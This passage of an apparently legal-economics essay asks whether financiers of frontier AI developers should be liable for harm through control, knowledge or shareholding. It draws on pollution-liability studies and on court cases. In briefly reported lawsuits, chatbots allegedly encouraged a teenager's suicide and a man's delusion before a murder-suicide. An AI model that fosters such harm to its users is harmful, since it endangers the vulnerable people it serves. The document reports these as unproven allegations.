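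Liability was only one reason banks inspected land. An audit could help a bank that later foreclosed argue that it had not known about the waste, although *Lender Liability Under CERCLA* notes that a buyer who looks hard enough to find the waste loses this defense. In 1991 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to check that banks' loan policies guarded against environmental liability, so some banks may have ordered audits to satisfy their supervisors. Polluted land is also poor collateral, even if the bank will never have to clean it up. Lenders were still requiring site assessments in 2024, long after the 1996 Act had removed most of their liability. Lenders can monitor a hazard when doing so is cheap, but nobody has separated the audits that liability caused from those that banks would have ordered anyway.

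### Charging more

Garber and Hammitt (1998), in *Risk Premiums for Environmental Liability*, tested whether investors wanted a higher return from chemical companies with more exposure to Superfund liability. They used the monthly stock returns of 73 companies and estimated that exposure raised the cost of capital for 23 larger ones by 0.25 to 0.40 percentage points a year between 1988 and 1992. That is $2.5 million to $4 million a year on $1 billion of capital.

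The evidence of an increase was weaker for smaller companies. This might be because shareholders bear less of the bill when a company would go bankrupt before paying it. The study shows investors charging for a company's liability rather than their own, and it does not measure whether the companies became cleaner.

A 2008 ruling against Apex Oil moved some of the cost of pollution onto creditors without making them liable. A company that reorganizes in bankruptcy keeps operating while it sheds some of its debts. The court decided that Apex could not shed certain duties to clean up its land, which meant that similar companies would have less left for their lenders after a reorganization. (The ruling matters much less when a company shuts down, as Starks observes in *Review of Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*.)

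*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* reports that stock and bond prices then fell at financially weak companies with such duties, and that these companies paid more to borrow. They also did more to prevent pollution, and their emissions of the relevant pollutants dropped. Banks raised the interest margin on new loans to heavy polluters near bankruptcy but not to other companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022).

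This suggests that creditors made companies safer, but shareholders also lost money, so managers may have cut pollution for the shareholders' sake, without any pressure from a bank.

Charging polluters more for loans does not always reduce pollution. *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) found that banks hardly charged for pollution risk when they had plenty of capital. Once regulators began testing whether a bank could survive a severe recession, the bank raised its margins on loans to polluters by about as much as it would for a fall of one or two notches in a borrower's credit rating. The higher margins did not reduce the borrowers' emissions.

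edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* describes a survey in which British banks were divided over whether liability would lead them to raise or lower interest rates. Lowering rates is a reasonable response for a bank with little competition, as in Balkenborg's model.

### What borrowers did after the 1996 Act

Researchers need to compare similar factories whose lenders faced different rules to learn whether lenders' liability affects pollution. The 1996 Act made this possible by replacing rules that varied by region with the same protection for lenders everywhere. Before the Act, federal courts in Georgia, Florida and Alabama had to follow the capacity-to-influence test from *Fleet Factors*, while courts in several other parts of the country held lenders liable only if they were actually involved in running the business.

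Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, followed about 3,400 plants from 1992 to 1999, about 250 of them in those three states. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups' pollution rather than its level, so lasting differences between the groups cancel out, as do national trends that affect both equally.

After the Act, on-site releases that could lead to a Superfund cleanup rose by about 13% at plants in the three states, relative to plants elsewhere. The share of plants with at least one hazardous-waste violation averaged 11.9% across the sample, and it rose by 2.5 percentage points in the three states. Plants there also made fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Their output did not measurably increase, so higher production does not explain the extra waste. Their air pollution, which Bellon treats as outside Superfund liability, stayed about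 the same.

These results contradict Pitchford's prediction that less lender liability would mean more care. They also count against the argument that fear of liability had kept banks from stepping in. If that fear had been the main obstacle, pollution in the three states should have fallen relative to elsewhere once the Act removed the legal risk.

The pattern across companies fits the idea that liable lenders had been restraining their borrowers. Pollution rose about 15 percentage points more at plants whose owners had a lot of debt, and 14 points more at those whose owners were close to bankruptcy. The increase was also larger for chemicals that cause cancer. Lenders have the most influence over companies that depend on borrowing, and they face the most risk when a company is close to bankruptcy because they may soon own its land.

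In 2021, however, Bellon had no good data on individual loans, so could not observe what lenders had demanded. Other researchers have documented loan contracts that require borrowers to conduct environmental audits, disclose incidents and clean up contamination, so banks can demand care. The 2026 revision of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* adds that lenders with more liability charged more, and may have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, which give a bank regular chances to refuse renewal.

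The evidence therefore shows the combined effect of whatever liable lenders did, but not how much came from loan prices and how much from loan conditions. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The revision reports a 14.7% fall in investment in pollution control, while the 2021 version reported a 37% drop in process changes, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

All the affected plants were in one region of the country, so some other change there could have caused the increase. Bellon checked twelve measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances and found no sign of such a change. The result for violations is more fragile, because it reverses if the analysis leaves out trends over time.

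The EPA's rule gave lenders in the three states some protection from 1992 until the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1994. If lender liability restrains pollution, releases there should have started to fall relative to other states after that decision. Bellon's yearly comparisons show no clear change before 1995, which raises another doubt. Lenders may never have trusted the rule, or there may have been too little time for an effect to appear, since a bill to protect them was before Congress by February 1995.

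### What parent companies did

A parent company usually has more control over a subsidiary than a bank has over a borrower, and knows more about it. In 1998, the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision gave some parents better protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, also used difference-in-differences to compare what happened at these parents' subsidiaries and at others after the decision.

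Subsidiaries of better-protected parents increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. As in Bellon's study, the evidence suggests that the cause was less investment in pollution control rather than higher production. In a November 2018 draft, Akey and Appel also checked whether companies had moved production between plants, and found that this did not explain the increase.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. In an earlier 2018 draft, Akey and Appel estimated that the decision raised the most affected parents' share prices by more than 1%, after adjusting for market movements. If those investors were right, the parents had expected to pay at least some of their subsidiaries' bills.

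This is good evidence that liability influences an owner who can decide how much a plant spends on safety. It is much weaker evidence about shareholders without that power, such as Amazon and Google at Anthropic. Both studies also measure routine releases rather than rare disasters. A company might cut its everyday waste by a tenth without addressing the risk of a large explosion.

### Changing where the money comes from

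If only the polluter is liable, its owners have a reason to borrow more, as the New York taxi owners did. Ulph and Valentini (2000), in *Environmental liability and the capital structure of firms*, looked for this behavior in data on American industries. Polluting industries borrowed more from banks when the law made only companies liable. When banks became liable too, this borrowing fell to slightly above its level before anyone was liable.

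Lender liability therefore seems to have removed one way for companies to avoid liability, without causing the collapse in lending that banks had predicted. This is compatible with the bankers' surveys, because many banks can each refuse a few applicants without much effect on total lending. But industry-wide data cannot show why borrowing fell. Banks may have refused to lend or charged too much, or companies that had been borrowing to protect their owners may no longer have wanted the loans.

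In the Small Business Administration's survey, firms that reported an environmental obstacle made more use of supplier credit, venture capital and leasing than other firms did. This is only a correlation, and such firms may have had other reasons to avoid banks. If liability did push them away from banks, it probably reduced oversight wherever the new financier knew less than the bank. Banks were also less concerned about environmental risk at firms they had lent to before, so a firm that changed lenders lost that advantage.

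An exemption for one kind of financier can also encourage companies to restructure. When Congress was considering a bill to protect mortgage lenders in 1991, Bill Roberts of the Environmental Defense Fund warned that polluters could set up their own credit companies to qualify as lenders, according to Donahue. The 1996 Act made this harder by restricting who counts as a lender when the borrower is an affiliate. None of these studies measures how often companies have tried this.

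### Why land is easier to inspect than an AI developer

Inspecting a site before lending works fairly well because the waste that worries the bank is often already in the ground. A consultant can test for it by established methods, and the results will still be roughly right when the bank pays out the loan. But the bank learns little from the inspection about how the borrower will handle future waste.

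A frontier developer is likely to use new money to build something that does not exist yet, so testing its best current model before a loan would be like inspecting the land before anyone has designed the factory. To know what it was financing, the lender would have to keep testing new models, ideally before their release, and employ people who could interpret the results. That would cost far more than a one-time fee of $12,785, and the developer would have to give those people access.

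Bellon's study is more relevant to continuous oversight because it covers what plants released year after year. But those plants had to report their releases of each chemical to the government, and official records listed their violations, so a bank could learn a good deal about a borrower without visiting it. A lender to an AI developer has no equivalent measure of how dangerous the developer's models are from one year to the next.

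Land was also the bank's collateral, so contamination could reduce what the bank recovered by selling it if the borrower defaulted. But chips that secure an AI developer's debts are worth about the same whether the models they trained are safe or dangerous, and a lender would learn nothing about the models by inspecting the chips.

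## What should make a financier liable: control, knowledge or a stake

A law could make financiers liable for uncompensated harm only if they directed the risky conduct (control), only if they knowingly helped with it (knowledge), or simply because they held the developer's shares or debt (a stake). Each rule leaves financiers a different way to avoid liability, so the choice of rule affects how they behave long before an accident.

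Suppose a single investor has put $10 billion into the developer that could cause the $100 billion attack. The attack would wipe out the investor's stake and leave $80 billion of unpaid harm. It has a 1% chance of happening each year, or 0.5% if the investor makes the developer install the safeguard. The table shows how much the investor would lose per year, on average.

| When the investor must pay the $80 billion | Loss if it stays out of safety decisions | Loss if it makes the developer install the safeguard |
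|---|---|---|
| Never | $100 million | $50 million |
| If it controls safety decisions | $100 million | $450 million |
| If it holds a stake | $900 million | $450 million |

Under a control rule, an investor that gets involved and halves the risk becomes liable, which raises its expected loss from $100 million to $450 million. It loses less by leaving tests and release dates to the developer, as the Future of Life Institute's draft would encourage. Under a stake rule, the investor pays whether or not it gets involved, so halving the risk saves it $450 million a year. But an investor with no influence over the developer can protect itself only by selling its shares or never buying them.

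A safe harbour, meaning a clause that protects specified conduct from liability, can stop a control rule from punishing oversight. Congress gave lenders one in 1996, letting them inspect a borrower's site and demand a cleanup without becoming liable for doing so. With a similar clause for AI, the investor in the example would save $50 million a year by insisting on the safeguard, so it would insist if oversight cost less than that. But most of the harm that the safeguard prevents would fall on other people, so a safe harbour would remove the legal risk of oversight without giving investors much financial reason to undertake it.

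Under a knowledge rule, an investor may be safest not reading the developer's test results. Suppose the results would show that releasing the model without a safeguard was dangerous. If the investor reads them and the developer then installs the safeguard, the investor's expected loss falls to $50 million, assuming courts accept that it is no longer helping with a dangerous release. If the developer refuses and a contract obliges the investor to keep funding it, the expected loss rises to $900 million. The investor is therefore better off leaving the results unread unless it is at least 94% sure that the developer would install the safeguard. An investor that is free to stop funding the developer can avoid this problem, but the developer may then find another investor that checks less carefully.

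### When oversight counts as control

CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned a chemical company whose Michigan plant polluted the ground around it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that controlling the subsidiary was not enough to make CPC liable under Superfund. A parent is liable for its own conduct only if it runs the polluting facility itself, which means managing or directing work related to waste, leaks or environmental compliance.

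A parent can therefore monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. The Court also presumed that people who served both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they made decisions about the plant. But one CPC manager had no post at the subsidiary and had still played a conspicuous part in handling its environmental problems, so the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine that manager's role.

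A cautious parent company will conclude that it should leave decisions about waste to the subsidiary's staff, even if its own experts know more. After the court's decision, emissions did rise at the subsidiaries that Akey and Appel studied, though their parents may instead have cut spending because they had less to lose. If courts applied the same test to AI, Amazon could safely review Anthropic's budget, but it could become liable if one of its engineers helped decide whether a model was ready for release.

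A lender can also acquire control gradually, through rights that each look ordinary. The grain trader Cargill financed a small grain elevator in Warren, Minnesota, which bought local farmers' crops and sold most of them to Cargill. When the elevator failed, it owed Cargill $3.6 million and 86 farmers about $2 million. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court made Cargill pay the farmers, because Cargill had controlled the elevator so closely that it was acting as Cargill's agent. Cargill's staff had decided that the elevator needed "strong paternal guidance" and constantly made recommendations. Cargill could also enter the premises and audit the books, and the elevator needed its consent to pay dividends or take out a mortgage.

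Many loan contracts contain some of these rights, but the court stressed that the combination was unusual. Cargill's motive also mattered, because it was lending to secure a supply of grain rather than to earn interest. Amazon and Google have a comparable motive at Anthropic, because they sell it computing power, but nothing public suggests that they supervise its managers as Cargill supervised the elevator's. The 1996 safe harbour covers only environmental liability, so it would not help a lender in Cargill's position. A bank that audited an AI developer and criticized its managers would have to rely on a court to judge whether its involvement was enough to make it liable.

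In November 2025, the High Court in London took a broader view of control in *Município de Mariana v BHP Group*, applying Brazilian law. The case concerned the Fundão dam, which held mining waste near the Brazilian town of Mariana and collapsed in 2015, killing 19 people. The dam belonged to Samarco, which the mining companies BHP and Vale owned in equal shares. The court found that BHP had jointly controlled Samarco and taken on responsibility for its activities, including risk assessment. It held BHP liable as a polluter, a form of liability that requires no fault, and also for negligence, because the collapse was foreseeable. It left the amount of damages to a later trial, and BHP said it would appeal.

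Brazil's environmental law covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity. Its Superior Court of Justice has even treated someone who finances environmental damage by others as one of its causes, which comes close to liability for a stake alone. BHP was much more than a financier, since it owned half of Samarco. But the BHP judgment might well discourage shareholders from putting their experts on another company's risk committee.

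A safe harbour for AI financiers would need to specify which kinds of oversight do not create liability. It could let them see test results before a release, send in their own evaluators, demand more testing and withhold money until the developer had done it. It would not protect an investor that pushed for an earlier release. The difficult case is an investor with a right to approve releases. Such an investor can stop a dangerous model, as supporters of extended liability hope, but if it approves one, victims can argue that it shared in the decision.

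### What counts as knowing help

Someone who helps another person commit a wrong can be liable for aiding and abetting it, even without controlling that person. The leading American case on how much help and knowledge this takes is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of someone killed in the attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack or tried to make it succeed, even though they knew the group was among their users and had arguably done too little to remove it.

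The relatives sued under an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court took its test from general tort law, and lower courts have since used it in other kinds of cases. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the test to gun makers whom Mexico accused of helping to arm its drug cartels, and again ruled for the defendants. Under these decisions, a bank that makes an ordinary loan to a frontier developer, knowing only that criminals sometimes misuse AI models, would probably not be liable.

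A financier faces a greater risk of liability if it knows about a specific danger or supplies something more specialized than money. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a plaintiff must show that the helper actually knew of the wrong. Carelessness or even recklessness in failing to notice it is not enough. The court also explained that ordinary business services do not count as substantial help.

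The banking cases that the court cited show how this can discourage a financier from investigating. Banks that merely overlooked warning signs of fraud in a customer's accounts escaped liability. But Wells Fargo had to face a claim over a Ponzi scheme because the victims alleged that its own investigator had examined the fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which they could use as evidence that the bank knew about the fraud.

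### Garcia's claims against Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI versions of fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on whether to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not find that Google had done what Garcia alleged.

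In Garcia's account, Shazeer and De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and continue the work. They left in November 2021 to start Character.AI. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud services and specialized chips in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model, rehired the founders and gave up the note.

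Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting. Conway refused to dismiss the claims. She first accepted that Google might be liable as a component maker. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial part in building the component into a product that became defective as a result.

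Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI's app was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, would not have been enough. If other courts follow this reasoning, a cloud company that adapts its systems closely to a developer's models could face liability even if it owns no shares in the developer.

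The aiding and abetting claim depended on what Google knew. Its employees had researched the dangers of its chatbots and warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's output. Conway thought this research could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. She also distinguished Google's help from Twitter's in *Taamneh*, because anyone could open a Twitter account, whereas Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

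Garcia used Google's research into LaMDA's dangers and its decision not to release the model as evidence against the company. A company that had done no safety research would have been harder to accuse of knowing about the danger. But Google could still have faced the component claim if it hadn't known, because product liability doesn't require knowledge.

On these two claims, Conway relied on the technology and services that Google allegedly supplied rather than on its convertible note. Garcia did not sue the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, although it had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). She also dropped her claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Conway also ruled that gaining access to models trained on users' conversations was too indirect a benefit for Google to owe Garcia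 money.

*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (Law360) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app or any component of it. No court decided whether that was true. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle lawsuits by several families. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies disclosed no terms (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders don't know how much of the money, if any, came from Google.

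### What Character.AI had left

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million.

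Lawsuits were only part of the reason. The company told the court that potential legal liabilities had added to its high costs, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing alone in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures from its chief executive that Bot Mutiny cites from the news site 404 Media.

Character.AI's list of creditors includes a trade claim by Google (an unpaid bill for goods or services) and claims from litigation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes two of the cases behind the litigation claims. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in January, and Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. Google has thus been Character.AI's noteholder, supplier, licensee, co-defendant and creditor, and it will now compete for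 whatever is left with those who have legal claims.

They may not have much to share. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a company backed by an investment fund won the app and the business, while Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the debts, and the costs of the bankruptcy will reduce it further. A judge must still approve the sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyers would ordinarily not take over the lawsuits.

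Google had agreed to the $2.7 billion deal only two years earlier. Character.AI's reported computing bills since then total about $250 million, so its running costs cannot account for most of the money, which presumably went to shareholders. Garcia had alleged in her lawsuit that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Whatever the deal's purpose, anyone who wins damages from Character.AI now has to collect them from what remains of the company, whereas someone who won damages from Google could be sure of getting paid.

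### The suits that name Microsoft

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California court that December. The bank claims that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Edelson (2026), the bank's law firm, calls the suit the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft.

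The bank alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to release the GPT-4o model in 2024. It also alleges that Microsoft approved the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune (2025). This accusation involves both knowledge and control, because Microsoft could have approved the release only if it had some say in it.

If the allegation is true, Microsoft had information about safety tests before the release and a chance to object. Supporters of extended liability want investors to have both. Holding Microsoft liable would punish it for using them badly, but other investors might then refuse to review releases. Immunity for approving a release, on the other hand, would let investors approve anything without risking liability. Basing liability on an investor's stake avoids this dilemma, because an investor that gave up its right to review releases would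 still be liable.

The bank has yet to prove any of this. The California court has consolidated the bank's suit with a dozen others against OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate to continue. But according to Daily Journal (2026), the judge was deciding whether the federal case should give way to the one in state court, not whether Microsoft is liable. No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's liability.

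Some plaintiffs have also sued investors without naming them. First County Bank sued twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors, and the parents of Adam Raine sued "John Doe Investors 1-10" in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. Plaintiffs use these placeholders for people they have not yet identified, so they don't by themselves show that any investor did something wrong. A more recent suit, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), describes Microsoft's financial stake in OpenAI but appears to seek damages only from OpenAI's own companies and Altman.

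An investor that only owned shares would have a strong defense. When the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether it had jurisdiction over Character.AI's founders, it set out when Florida law lets a court disregard limited liability. The shareholder must have dominated the company so completely that the company had no independent existence, and must have misused the corporate form in a way that injured the plaintiff. Owning all the shares is not enough. Making shareholders liable merely for holding a stake would therefore require legislation, such as a law requiring each shareholder to pay for uncompensated harm in proportion to its holding.

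### Why a frontier catastrophe would be harder to pin on a financier

The lawsuits against Google and Microsoft concern the deaths of individuals, and either company could pay large damages for each death. After the $100 billion attack, a financier that had aided the developer could be liable for all $80 billion of uncompensated harm, however small its stake. Judges might be reluctant to impose that liability on a company that had not built the model.

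Google's alleged role at Character.AI was also unusual. Garcia claimed that Google had developed the original model, employed both founders and then hired them back. Most financiers of frontier developers have supplied money, chips or computing power to companies that design their own models. Microsoft's alleged part in approving GPT-4o is closer to what a financier might do before a catastrophe, so the case brought by Adams's estate would be the more useful precedent if it reached a judgment.

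Knowledge would also be harder to prove for a catastrophe. Google's researchers had described in advance how people might become attached to a chatbot, which is roughly what Garcia says happened to her son. A catastrophe might be the first of its kind, and it might depend on an attacker the developer had never heard of. OpenAI already argues, in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and its investors would have known even less.

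Financiers know about the danger in general, if only from the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. If courts treated such a warning as knowledge, almost every shareholder would count as knowing, and a knowledge rule would work much like a stake rule. If courts required knowledge of the particular danger that led to the disaster, as *Taamneh* suggests they would, hardly any financier would have to pay, and those who did would mostly be the ones who had asked to see the test results.

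## Making shareholders pay for unpaid harm

An investor that is liable simply for holding shares can't avoid liability by not reading test results or staying out of decisions. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much each shareholder owes. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes that each pay the same fraction of the unpaid harm as it owns of the company, a rule known as pro rata liability.

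After the $100 billion attack, which leaves $80 billion unpaid, an investor who owned 15% of the developer would owe $12 billion, and one who owned a millionth of it would owe $80,000. Both would probably also lose the value of their shares. If the developer had been worth $100 billion, the smaller investor would have lost $100,000 on the shares before being billed for the $80,000.

By the time Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven large companies. One of them, Johns-Manville, left its victims a $1.7 billion trust fund, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

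### Why victims differ from lenders

Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contractual debts. A bank can check what a company owns before it lends, then charge more or ask the owners for a guarantee. People who lose their electricity and savings in a cyberattack had no agreement with the developer. Limited liability lets the developer's owners alone decide how much of their wealth is available to compensate these people.

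The proposal would pay lenders before victims. If a developer had $30 billion of assets and owed $60 billion to its bank and cloud suppliers and $100 billion to victims, the bank and suppliers would take the whole $30 billion. The victims would claim their $100 billion from the shareholders, including $15 billion from a 15% shareholder. If the developer were Anthropic, Amazon would collect money as a supplier and pay victims as a shareholder.

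Lenders could agree to be repaid after victims in return for higher interest. Hansmann and Kraakman expect lenders to do this where they can bear the risk more cheaply than shareholders can. They think a law that forced liability on every lender would make credit scarce for companies whose lenders are poorly placed to bear that risk.

### How liability would reach the managers

Few shareholders would know about the $200 million safeguard or be able to order a developer to install it. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on share prices instead. Without the safeguard, the 1% yearly chance of an attack would cost shareholders an average of $800 million a year in extra liability, so buyers would pay less for the shares. The safeguard would halve that cost, saving shareholders $400 million a year. The developer's own saving of $100 million brings the total to $500 million a year.

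Shareholders split the cost and the saving in proportion to their stakes. An investor with 15% of the shares bears $30 million of the cost and saves $75 million a year, while one with a millionth of the shares bears $200 and saves $500. Both should want the safeguard, but a gain of $300 would not be worth the time the smaller investor would spend looking for it.

Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a wealthy investor who owns 5% of a hotel company, while two hoteliers with no money own the rest. If a fire leaves $200 million in damages unpaid, the investor owes all of it under joint and several liability, but only her 5% share, $10 million, under a pro rata rule. Shareholders who could owe everything would have to keep track of how rich the other shareholders were, which is impractical when shares trade every day. A pro rata rule spares them this, but it leaves the fire's victims $190 million short.

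Critics doubt that shareholder liability can influence managers whom the shareholders do not control. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the same doubt would apply to ordinary corporate liability. A $3 billion judgment against a company worth $2 billion already costs its shareholders $2 billion, and they had no more control over the harm behind that $2 billion than over the harm behind the unpaid $1 billion. They add that even if managers ignored the share price, lower returns would stop some dangerous companies from raising money at all.

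That is a good answer to anyone who accepts that companies should pay damages. But *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) also relies on the threat of a takeover, in which somebody buys the cheap shares and replaces the managers. That threat would not work at Anthropic, because buying its public shares would not give the buyer control of the board. A lower share price would affect its managers mainly through their own shares and the cost of raising money.

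### Which date fixes who pays

If the law made whoever owned the shares when a court ruled pay for the harm, shareholders could avoid paying by selling or giving their shares to people without money during the case. Charging whoever owned the shares when the harm occurred would prevent this, but some harms have no clear date. Asbestos injured people gradually over ten or twenty years, so a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had owned shares in that time.

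Hansmann and Kraakman chose a date in between. Liability would fall on whoever held shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that such claims are highly probable, or when the company dissolves without a successor that takes on its obligations. Managers could announce the date, and a court could set one if they delayed. Anyone who bought shares afterwards would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could resume.

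For a sudden attack on the power grid, the date that determines which shareholders are liable would probably be the day of the attack or soon after. A venture capital firm that had financed the model and sold its shares a year earlier would owe nothing, even if the developer had skipped the safeguard while the firm was an owner. The firm would have paid indirectly if buyers had noticed the danger and offered less for its shares. If the danger was secret, the buyers would bear the loss.

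A fixed date also creates a conflict between old and new shareholders. The old ones are liable for the unpaid harm, but the new ones may control the company while it defends the lawsuits, and could reject a reasonable settlement because the old shareholders would pay if the company lost. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest buying insurance after the accident, as the owners of the MGM hotel did after a fire, or putting a separate committee in charge of the settlement. Insurance bought this late would help only if the expected claims were too small to bankrupt the company.

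### Collecting from shareholders

The legal scholar Leebron shared many of Hansmann and Kraakman's doubts about limited liability, but he wanted to keep it for publicly traded companies because he thought collecting from their shareholders would almost never be worth the cost. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) estimates that enforcing a pro rata rule against a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits.

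Hansmann and Kraakman expected far fewer disputes, because a shareholder could contest only whether it had held the shares on the relevant date. Courts could charge collection costs to any shareholder who contested the debt and lost, and a bankruptcy trustee could sell the smallest debts to a collection agency. Institutions already held about 45% of American shares in 1990, so much of the money would come from a few large payers.

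They also thought that most shareholders could afford to pay. In their worst case, the unpaid harm is five times the company's value, so an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000. An AI catastrophe could exceed that ratio. If Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, caused $20 trillion of harm and paid $240 billion of it, the same investor would owe about $66,000.

Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, objected that a single state could not enforce the rule. As Hansmann and Kraakman recount the argument, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its shareholders' liability, and an Illinois court has no constitutional power over someone in Massachusetts who merely owns shares in a Delaware company.

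Hansmann and Kraakman reply by citing *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914), which concerned an Arizona company whose charter exempted shareholders from personal liability. The Supreme Court let California apply its own liability rule to an out-of-state shareholder because the company's founders had planned to do business in California. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the extent of a state's power is unsettled, and they agree with Alexander that a federal statute would be better. The objection therefore matters most for state laws, and adding a pro rata clause to the Future of Life Institute's draft would invite years of argument over jurisdiction.

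### Selling the shares to someone who cannot pay

*The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest, 1992) raised a harder problem, which is that investors whom courts cannot make pay can outbid the investors the rule is supposed to influence. For example, a 15% stake in the hypothetical developer carries an average of $120 million a year in extra liability for an investor that a court can make pay, but none for other investors, so the stake is worth more to them.

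*Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) describes several ways Grundfest expected investors to avoid shareholder liability. A company could replace most of its shares with convertible bonds, whose holders are formally creditors. A bank could set up a fund that owned only the dangerous company's shares and finance it by selling debt and options. Investors could also hold their shares in countries that refuse to enforce American judgments.

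Hansmann and Kraakman would have courts treat convertible bonds as shares if a company had used them to avoid liability, and hold a fund's investors liable if the fund had no other purpose. Under such a rule, courts might have to decide why Amazon holds Anthropic's convertible notes as well as its shares. Nothing suggests that Amazon chose the notes to avoid liability, so they would probably still count as debt.

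To deal with foreign shareholders, they suggest that in dangerous industries at least 60% of the shares, a figure they chose arbitrarily, should belong to investors whom American courts can reach, unless the company buys a lot of insurance. A possible refinement would make the reachable shareholders also cover what the unreachable ones owe. If 30% of the developer's shares were out of reach, the 15% holder would then owe $17.1 billion instead of $12 billion. But its liability would again depend on who the other shareholders were, which a pro rata rule is meant to avoid.

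LoPucki would instead require foreign owners to accept the authority of American courts, and bar those who did not pay from doing business in the United States. This could pressure SoftBank to pay, since it presumably wants to keep investing there. It would put less pressure on a fund created for a single investment.

Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that many people were rich enough to buy a chemical plant, too poor to pay for its accidents, and willing to risk bankruptcy. But they cite one example, a Texas oil trader who in 1990 offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, and planned to move to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts. Frontier developers need much more money than an oil trader has, but sovereign wealth funds have enough, and American courts could find it hard to collect from a foreign state.

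### Spreading risk and holding large stakes

Investors reduce their risk by holding shares in many companies. Easterbrook and Fischel argued in 1985 that unlimited liability would undermine this strategy, because each new holding would add another chance of losing everything. Leebron found that the problem largely disappears if shareholders are liable only for accidents and only in proportion to their holdings. He still worried that collectors would pursue mutual funds and ignore small investors, which would make the funds less attractive.

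Under a pro rata rule that courts enforced evenly, a fund with $1 trillion in assets and a 2% stake in the developer would owe $1.6 billion, or 0.16% of its assets. The fund's investors would owe money themselves only if the fund ran out of assets, so small investors would have more reason to invest through a fund.

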